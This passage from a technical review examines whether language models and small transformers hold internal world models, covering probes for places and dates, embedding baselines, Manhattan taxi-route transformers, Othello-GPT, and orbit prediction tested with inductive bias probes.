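The article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death. They match the R² of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large mistakes can offset many good predictions. Pythia evidently places a typical name much more accurately than the article vectors do but gets some names badly wrong. Llama-2-7B has the best R² and median error of the three on coordinates.

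None of these representations orders places well within countries. Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions for Llama-2-7B with the average prediction for the place's actual country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discarded everything the probe had predicted about positions within countries. The probe therefore lost more accuracy by confusing countries than it gained by distinguishing places within them.

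The probes also fail when a whole continent is missing from their training data. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, its median longitude error there was about 152°, roughly the difference between Chicago and Pakistan. This is a hard test even for a network with a good map, because a linear probe has to extrapolate to a region outside its training data. Longitude also jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, which a linear function can't reproduce. Still, the failure means the probes depend heavily on having training examples from each region.

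For dates, the language models did a little better when Barenholtz left one long period at a time out of the probe's training data. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below 0. These results are weak, but they suggest that the models' representation of chronology extends slightly beyond the periods used to train the probe.

### What the names give away

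An even simpler baseline uses only the letters of the name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained ordinary regression methods on the counts, reaching an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.60 for historical figures. Spelling can indicate a name's language, which often indicates the region. Averaged word vectors do no better, although the comparison is rough because Garg allowed nonlinear methods and Barenholtz excluded names without a vector. Some of the averaged vectors' accuracy may therefore come from the language a name appears to be in, such as Polish or Japanese.

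Garg then calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the language model covers:

(probe's R² − spelling's R²) / (1 − spelling's R²)

For places worldwide, Llama-2-70B closes about 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score, or (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61). The share is 75% for the United States and 58% for historical figures. For New York City it is only 4%, since spelling alone scores 0.33 and the model scores 0.36. Many names there contain a borough or a number, so the probes provide no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

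Garg's test is close to the condition that a world model be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could read the same facts from the input. Llama-2 passes at the scale of the world and of the United States. Barenholtz's baseline is more demanding because static embeddings contain knowledge, drawn from a large collection of text, that isn't in a place's name. A network can pass Garg's test by encoding which country a place is in, but it has to encode something that word associations lack to beat Barenholtz's baseline.

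### Why word associations contain geography

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static embeddings contain coordinates at all. They start from how strongly two words are associated in text:

association of i and j ≈ log [ P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

Two words are positively associated if they appear together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues found that for months, years and places, the strength of the association depends mainly on how far apart the two are in time or space. "March" and "April" are associated about as strongly as "September" and "October", because both pairs are one month apart.

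They prove that when the association between two words depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name, the word vectors consist of waves. For the months, the two strongest components are the cosine and sine of the time of year, so the twelve vectors form a circle. Historical years form an open curve because they don't repeat. For places on a map, the strongest components change slowly across the territory. A linear probe can estimate a year or a latitude by adding up these waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise.

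The predicted shapes appear in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the data on how often months occur together from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because other words are also associated with particular months. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

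This blurs the distinction between "surface statistics" and "a model of the world". People write about nearby places together, so a good summary of word associations also captures some geography. Static embeddings arguably contain a crude map too, but Barenholtz's comparison still shows that a high probe score is not evidence that a language model has learned anything beyond those associations.

Context helps separate meanings that a static embedding has to combine in one vector, such as "May" the month and "may" the verb. Karkada and colleagues show that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer in a language model.

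### What the challenge leaves standing

Several of Barenholtz's results favour language models, and he does not conclude that they lack world models. Llama-2-7B's advantage over static embeddings in predicting coordinates is too large to be noise. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions and the static vectors only 300, but reducing the activations to 300 dimensions barely lowered R². Averaging the input embeddings of the name's tokens did only about as well as the static embeddings, so most of the gain comes from what the network computes as it processes the name.

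One of his follow-up tests also suggests that the network encodes more about positions within countries than the main comparison indicates. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. The coordinates became unreadable, with an R² of 0.01 or less. But a new probe fitted to the remaining activations ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. This is probably because the original probe had to fit the much larger differences between countries. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore has some information about where places are within a country that averaged word vectors lack. This information is imprecise, since a correlation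 of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variation.

The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. A language model has to infer from a few tokens which London a text is about, while each article vector is already tied to the right place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can support this kind of probe score once somebody has identified the place, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

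The comparison stops at Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and larger models may encode finer positions. Newer studies often probe models after further training on spatial tasks, so they don't directly test what models learn from ordinary text. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that linear probes could read landmarks' coordinates from a model trained on descriptions of how places relate to their neighbours, and that nonlinear probes were more accurate. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used nonlinear probes on models tuned to predict the location of a described place, and found the most precise locations in the later layers. A model about to write a latitude must represent it somewhere near its output, so this is weaker evidence that maps emerge without spatial training than finding coordinates in a model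 trained only to predict text.

### Changing the encoded date or place

Interventions can show whether a language model uses information about places and dates, which static embeddings can't do. So far, interventions give better evidence for dates than for places.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" whose activity follows the location or date of the thing named, although the network never received coordinates or dates as labels. The activity of one time neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and held this neuron at a series of fixed values. This changed the decade the model predicted in all three cases.

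The effects of switching neurons off were harder to interpret. Switching off one space neuron worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate, such as those that name a tropical climate type. Switching off another worsened them most where the next word was "Europe". These results are consistent with both neurons representing location, but also with one representing climate and the other Europe.

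Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for the whole curve along which Llama-2-7B arranges release dates, instead of a single direction. His probe learns the functions of the date that can best be read linearly from the activations. He found that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are roughly separate along the curve. When he moved the activations along it, the model's completions about songs, films and books shifted towards the year he chose. This is good evidence that the model uses its encoded date for this kind of question. He also applied the probe to places in the United States and found that many states are roughly separate, but he intervened only on dates.

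For places, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested two smaller models. They changed GPT-Neo's activations for a city so that a probe read its coordinates more or less accurately, and then had the model complete "is located in the country of". Edits that made the probe less accurate reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, while edits that made the probe more accurate raised the model's accuracy by only 0.0018. They suggest the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do. But an edit that keeps pushing activations away from the right coordinates may damage much else in them, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model relies on coordinates.

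In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo until the probe's output matched the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They then used a classifier, trained on the model's last layer, to predict the country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but the predicted country didn't change. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, flipping a disc in the encoded board reliably changed which moves the network predicted. GPT-Neo probably also stores the link between Tokyo and Japan in ways that the edit didn't change.

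Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of location, the positions of objects in a scene that the prompt describes. They gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for "above", "left" and other relations. They then added these directions back in to steer the model towards a chosen relation, and they take the results as evidence that the model uses the directions. However, they counted an edit as successful when the right word appeared in the output, so the edit may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any representation of the scene.

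The geometry also didn't fully match an internal three-dimensional space. At layer 24, the directions for "left" and "right" were within about 15° of opposite, but those for "in front" and "behind" were 84° away from opposite, which makes them almost unrelated. "In front" and "behind" looked like opposites only after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions.

A better test of whether a model has a map would be to shift its representation of a city's location by a few hundred kilometres, within the same country, and check whether its answers about distances and neighbouring towns change to match. Representing only the city's country wouldn't be enough to produce that result, and neither would making a single word more likely.

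## Does a model that gives valid directions have a coherent map?

A model that gives valid directions does not necessarily have a coherent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The models gave legal directions almost every time, but their mistakes implied a city whose streets could not exist. A reanalysis from September 2026 found that one of these models contains an accurate street map and goes wrong mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position. The original criticism largely holds for the two models trained on more realistic routes.

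Vafa and colleagues started from records of New York taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, the turns in order (such as "N, NW, E") and a final token for arrival. The sequence doesn't include the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer the taxi's position from the turns, much as Othello-GPT has to infer the board from the moves.

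They made three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each ride (120 million tokens). For the second, they lengthened streets at random to mimic traffic and took the shortest paths on the altered maps (1.7 billion tokens). The third contained random walks along legal streets, with the taxi's stopping place counted as its destination (4.7 billion tokens). The model trained on the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two models had 1.5 billion each. Given a new origin and destination, the first model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

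### Why legal next moves prove little

A model that allowed exactly the legal turns in every situation would also allow exactly the legal routes, because a route is legal if every turn in it is legal. But a model can be almost perfect on single turns and have no information about the situation, so a high score on single turns doesn't establish that it has a coherent map.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into the columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Now take a "model" that ignores the game and picks each column with probability 1/7. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only the last of these 1,001 heights makes a move there illegal. The share of boards on which all seven moves are legal is therefore

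(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The guesser is certain to pick a legal move on more than 99% of boards, although it represents nothing about any of them.

You have to look further ahead to expose it. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 900 discs on one and 990 on the other. Both boards allow the same next ten moves, but dropping eleven more discs into the first column is legal only on the first board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that any two distinct states have some continuation that is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long.

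### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the taxi task, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. *Sequence compression* tests whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. *Sequence distinction* tests whether it treats routes to different states differently and in the right way.

Suppose a taxi can reach corner P by driving east and then north, or north and then east. If the destination is the same, a model should allow the same continuations after either route. From P, the street runs north for two blocks and then ends. A model that allows "N, N" after the first route but not after the second has made a compression error. From another corner, Q, the street runs north for five blocks, so "N, N" is legal from both corners but "N, N, N" is legal only from Q. A model that allows "N, N, N" after a route to P has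 failed to distinguish the corners, even though the first two moves are legal.

A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. For compression, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route and checked whether it allowed them all after the other. A single rejection meant that the pair failed. For distinction they reported two scores:

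- recall = the share of real differences between two states that the model's verdicts reflect
- precision = the share of differences in the model's verdicts that are real

A model that ignored its route entirely would pass every compression trial but have a distinction recall of 0, so neither test is enough alone.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
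|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models do very well on the older tests. Their top prediction is nearly always a legal turn, and a linear probe on the last layer usually identifies the current intersection. The random-walk model also distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but it fails half of the compression trials. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, the same model scored 1.00 on compression, so its errors appear only in later turns.

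The compression test is very strict. If each continuation has 60 moves, a trial covers 30 × 60 = 1,800 moves. If differences between verdicts were independent, a model whose verdicts differed on about one move in 2,600 would pass only half of its trials. They probably aren't independent, since one error can lead to others, but a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the model is wrong about half of the city.

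How far the random-walk model seems to be from the true map also depends a lot on the choice of a 1% threshold. At a threshold of 0.01%, the model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, which looks much more like a good map. Vafa and colleagues rightly point out that no threshold produced a perfect model. At 10% the compression score fell to 0.16, and at 0.0001% the distinction recall fell to 0.11.

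The shortest-path model's low recall may also partly reflect its training. It was trained only on shortest paths, so it would tend to give a very low probability to legal turns that aren't on one. This doesn't explain its precision of 0.35, which means that most of the distinctions it made between states were wrong.

### An impossible city, and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations and ran them through a reconstruction algorithm, which was given the locations of the real intersections. The algorithm used a real street wherever one fitted. When a model took a turn that didn't exist, the algorithm added a false street of limited length, chosen to make as many of the following turns legal as possible.

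The map from the random-walk model contained streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. About a fifth of the model's routes were invalid on these random pairs, many more than on ordinary test routes. To test whether random errors could explain the map's flaws, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and randomly mislabelled turns at the same error rate. The map built from these altered routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

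This control rules out random errors in the model's output, but it doesn't rule out a good map combined with a wrong position. If a model briefly represents the taxi as being at the wrong intersection, its next few turns may all be legal from there. The algorithm would then add a false street leading to an intersection where those turns are possible.

Detours show why a coherent map matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues had each model choose a route turn by turn, but sometimes replaced its choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. When they replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% with the legal turn the model rated least likely, only 6% of its rides were valid. Replacing 10% of turns in either way barely affected the random-walk model. Even with 75% replaced,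 74% of its rides were valid with random turns and 51% with the least likely ones.

A route planner that works only when the driver follows its directions hasn't learned the city in the sense most people would want. The random-walk and shortest-path models differed in the realism of their training routes, but the random-walk model was also larger and trained on about 40 times as much text. The noisy-shortest-path model helps separate the effects of scale and route variety. It was as large as the random-walk model and trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, but did no better than the shortest-path model on compression or detours. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than their number.

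### The same tests on Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and one on championship games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. Its games were all legal when it chose every move, but when 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones, only 5% of games were free of errors. The random-game model completed at least 97% of games without errors at every rate of random replacement tested.

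These results fit the finding that the championship model represents the board less well. They also show that a small transformer can come close to a perfect score on the compression test when its training data cover the possible positions broadly.

Vafa and colleagues tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across the eight models, compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2-70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

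All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind those of late 2026, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Vafa and colleagues also measured the models' written answers, not their activations. The puzzles do show that a model can score highly on finished problems and still judge equivalent ones inconsistently.

### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

Directions that imply an impossible city could come from a bad map, or from a good map and a wrong position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations at moments when the taxi was there, and subtracted the average over all moments:

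direction for an intersection = average activations there − average activations overall

They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18, this method identified the right intersection for 99.7% of moments on new rides. It was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

The directions also contain the layout of the city. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it was not trained on, with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

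They did test whether it uses the encoded intersection, with an edit that they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so it should go east. Another intersection lies one block south of the destination, and from there the right move is north. The edit subtracts the direction for the real intersection and adds the direction for the other one, once, at layer 11:

new activations = old activations + 1.5 × (direction for the other intersection) − 1.5 × (direction for the real one)

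The edit succeeds if the model now goes north. In 200 test scenes, the model made the move that fitted the new position 93.0% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used random intersections. Of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested, 94.0% passed in more than half of their scenes. In terms of the causal condition, the model's encoded position determines its next move in these scenes.

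A map must include where each street leads as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model represents these connections. In the first, they added the direction for one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight possible turns to predict the next intersection from the model's activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right for 89.2% of turns from intersections not seen in training, and for 0.03% when the answers were shuffled.

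So the model represents most streets and nearly all intersections. The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker, since roughly a tenth of the probes' answers were wrong. Neither test shows that the model looks up where a street leads before choosing a turn. The evidence is clearer for the legal turns from each intersection, because reading the intersection directions through the model's own output layer recovered the complete set for 99.4% of intersections.

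To reach its destination, a taxi needs a direction to head in as well as legal turns. The model represents this direction in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in its activations where the angle encodes the bearing from the taxi to the destination. The bearing they read from this plane had a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed in that direction over the next 12 moves, with the same median error.

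On trips to destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the share of rides that arrived from 94% to 23%, although 99.5% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had no effect. A test that checks only whether moves are legal would therefore not detect that a model navigates poorly.

### How a good map produces wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the model's illegal turns to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 of them, so the directions must overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour's.

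A little algebra shows how overlap leads to confusion. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let θ be the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The wrong direction picks up w cos θ from the true signal, so without noise the true intersection leads by

w − w cos θ = w(1 − cos θ)

Noise reverses the order if it favours the wrong direction by more than this lead. If cos θ = 0.65, the lead is 175 at w = 500 but only 87.5 at w = 250, so noise that was harmless at w = 500 can put the taxi at the wrong intersection at w = 250. A smaller angle also reduces the lead, so less noise is needed to cause the mistake.

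Many such slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. In 91% of cases, an intersection's direction is closer to the average for its own set of legal turns than to the average for any other set. The model can also recover, because it computes the taxi's current position largely from its representations of recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

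The serious mistakes cluster in situations that training almost never covered. In Vafa and colleagues' map reconstruction, origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Moments at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these harder ones, but 57.4% of the illegal turns happened there. The position signal was unusually weak at these moments.

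Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the activations just before illegal turns. Removing the noise among the intersection directions, while keeping the true signal, cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. They also caused illegal turns in healthy rides by weakening the signal and adding noise. Together, these results are convincing evidence that interference causes the errors, but they don't explain why the signal weakens so sharply late in long rides.

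The same account explains much of the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the model's activations identified the right intersection after both routes. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away, though the position at the end of the two routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases.

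The test was meant to compare two states at the point where the routes meet, but it therefore also detected errors that arose during the next 80 or so moves. Its failures are not good evidence that the model had put the two routes at different places on its map. The two states may still differ, because both can represent the same intersection while one has a weaker signal or more noise, and that difference could grow later.

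### How much of the criticism survives?

Beckmann and colleagues tested their account most directly by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The representation of position works when the signal is strong enough, which would be hard to explain if the map were incoherent.

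The claim that this model has an incoherent map therefore looks wrong. Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the model's routes, which reflected both an accurate map and unreliable tracking. Their more general point still holds, because the model had a serious weakness despite its nearly perfect next turns, and their tests found it without access to the activations.

Even with the correction, compression remained well below 1 and more than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so much is left unexplained. The correction also relied on a separate program that followed the taxi on the true map and supplied the right intersection after each move. The model had no comparable check of its own. In about 24% of its illegal turns, the true intersection was still the most active one, but weaker signals from other intersections led to a turn that was illegal there. As in the chess models, information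 that could have ruled out the move was present but did not prevent it.

The reanalysis doesn't show a coherent map in the shortest-path model either. The averaging method read only 12.7% of the model's intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the street probes were right only 23.5% of the time. These figures are compatible with the 91% accuracy of Vafa and colleagues' position probe, because a trained probe reads position better than the averages do. In a separate test of this model by Beckmann and colleagues, a trained linear probe was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. Yet teleportation succeeded in only 20.5% of attempts with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averages. The shortest-path model contains much of the information about position, but there is little sign of a map that reliably guides its turns.

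### What better training data and objectives change

Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on five models, which allows a rough comparison of training data and training objectives. The networks in the last two rows are narrower, with 384 dimensions instead of the large random-walk model's 1,600. "Next-latent" means the network also learned to predict its own next internal state.

| Training | Intersections read with ≥90% accuracy | Streets (probe) | Rides without an illegal turn | Success with detours | Compression |
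|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Random walks, narrower network, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The choice of routes makes by far the largest difference. The narrower networks give valid directions more reliably than the large one and put the taxi at the wrong intersection less often, but their maps are not clearly better. They also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so their shape may not explain these improvements.

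Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, developed the extra objective because ordinary training gives a transformer little reason to summarise the past. Its attention can always look up earlier tokens, so it need not keep everything important in one up-to-date state. During training, they therefore add a small network that receives the transformer's current final-layer state and the next token, and has to predict the next state. The loss becomes

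loss = error in the next token + a × error in the next state + b × mismatch between the token predictions from the real and predicted states

where a and b are fixed weights. If the current state is enough to predict the next token, and the state plus that token is enough to predict the next state, then repeating the two steps predicts the whole future. Teoh and colleagues prove that a model meeting both conditions exactly must hold in its current state everything from the past that matters for prediction. The small network isn't needed once training ends.

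They report that this raised compression on the Manhattan random walks from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with random detours from 85% to 95%. The effective number of dimensions the states use fell from 160 to 53. These scores aren't comparable with Vafa and colleagues' 0.50, partly because Teoh and colleagues tested only trips with a possible route of at most 50 moves. On the original test, compression improved by about half as much (see table). Training the network to predict several future tokens at once also reached 95% on detours, so next-latent prediction isn't the only way to make navigation more robust. Its most distinctive benefit is that the network encodes streets better, which makes sense because predicting the next state requires the network to represent where a turn leads.

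Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can teach it false connections. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E made it distinguish less between them. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by tying the model's predictions to the internal states it has when it processes the real route.

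They tested this combined objective on the Manhattan shortest paths, where better training would be most useful. Training the model to predict up to eight tokens ahead raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid rides with 1% random detours from 69.2% to 73.3%, but it lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285. The combined objective improved on ordinary training in some respects, but it made up for very little of what the shortest-path data lacked.

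## Do accurate predictions show that a model has learned the underlying laws?

A model can predict planetary orbits almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the forces behind them. Johannes Kepler's ellipses gave astronomers accurate positions for the planets, but they needed Isaac Newton's laws to explain the ellipses and to answer questions about anything other than orbits. Researchers have used this example to ask what a network learns from sequences.

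A model can predict a planet's next position without representing the planet's current state or the rule that governs how that state changes. The state is whatever determines the planet's future, which is its position, its velocity and the mass of its star. The rule describes how any such state changes, which for planets is Newton's law. A network might predict well by continuing a familiar curve, or it might encode the state accurately but update it with shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar cases.

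### The inductive bias probe

A few examples usually fit many patterns, so anything that learns from them must favour some patterns over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this bias to test whether a network has learned a world model. If it has, it should generalise in terms of that model's states when it learns a new task from little data.

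Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. After training a network to predict the next token, they proceed as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) on 100 examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the position it leads to.
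3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, always starting from the original network.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. A network that relies on position should give both the same label every time, whatever that label is, while one that relies on the number of moves to the right will often give them different labels. One score measures how similarly the network treats sequences that lead to the same state, and another measures how well it separates sequences that lead to different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They resemble the compression and distinction tests for street maps, but they measure what a network learns next instead of what it already outputs.

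Every network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the five-position line always predicted a legal move. Yet the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running state after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

### Orbits without Newton's law

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions weekly in half of the sequences and every six months in the other half. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position.

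The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. But when Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

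F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In a test on our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. One result was

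F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂)

which makes no physical sense. Four other samples of predictions produced four other formulas, three of which left out distance altogether. The task was feasible, because a simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases recovered Newton's law from all five samples. However, that method received the true masses, positions and velocities, while the transformer had to infer them. Its failure could therefore lie in how it represents the state, in the rule, or in both.

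Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion is slightly too strong. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and test set, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits the network's predictions well. The differing formulas are still good evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law.

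### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

The main objection to the probe is that fine-tuning changes the network being measured. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar physical parameters, the linear probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation was 0.05.

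Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and distance. They blame narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the result of the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe drawing the masses of the stars in that test from a wide range.

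Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also make it look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly, and a linear probe for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning.

The objection weakens the claim that the orbit network contained no information about force, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The linear probe's predictions were off by 24.5% on average, and the formula recovered from them combined a 1/r² term with an unexplained remainder. Other functions that decrease with distance would also correlate with the true force. Internò and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the information to predict orbits. The network may encode something close to force without using it when it learns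 a new task.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the problem started with the tokens. The vectors for neighbouring bins are random and unrelated when training starts, so the network has to learn from data that the bins are close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors in Vafa and colleagues' released network with an R² of only 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that the network can't compute distances or forces without accurate positions. But later layers must contain more precise positions than the token vectors do, because the network predicted orbits so well.

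They made three changes in a simpler setting, with one planet orbiting a fixed star:

- They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers instead of tokens.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Otherwise, small errors built up as the network fed its predictions back into itself, and the planet often ended up in the sun or flew away.
- They limited the network to the last two positions.

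The limit works because Newton's law is local in time. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

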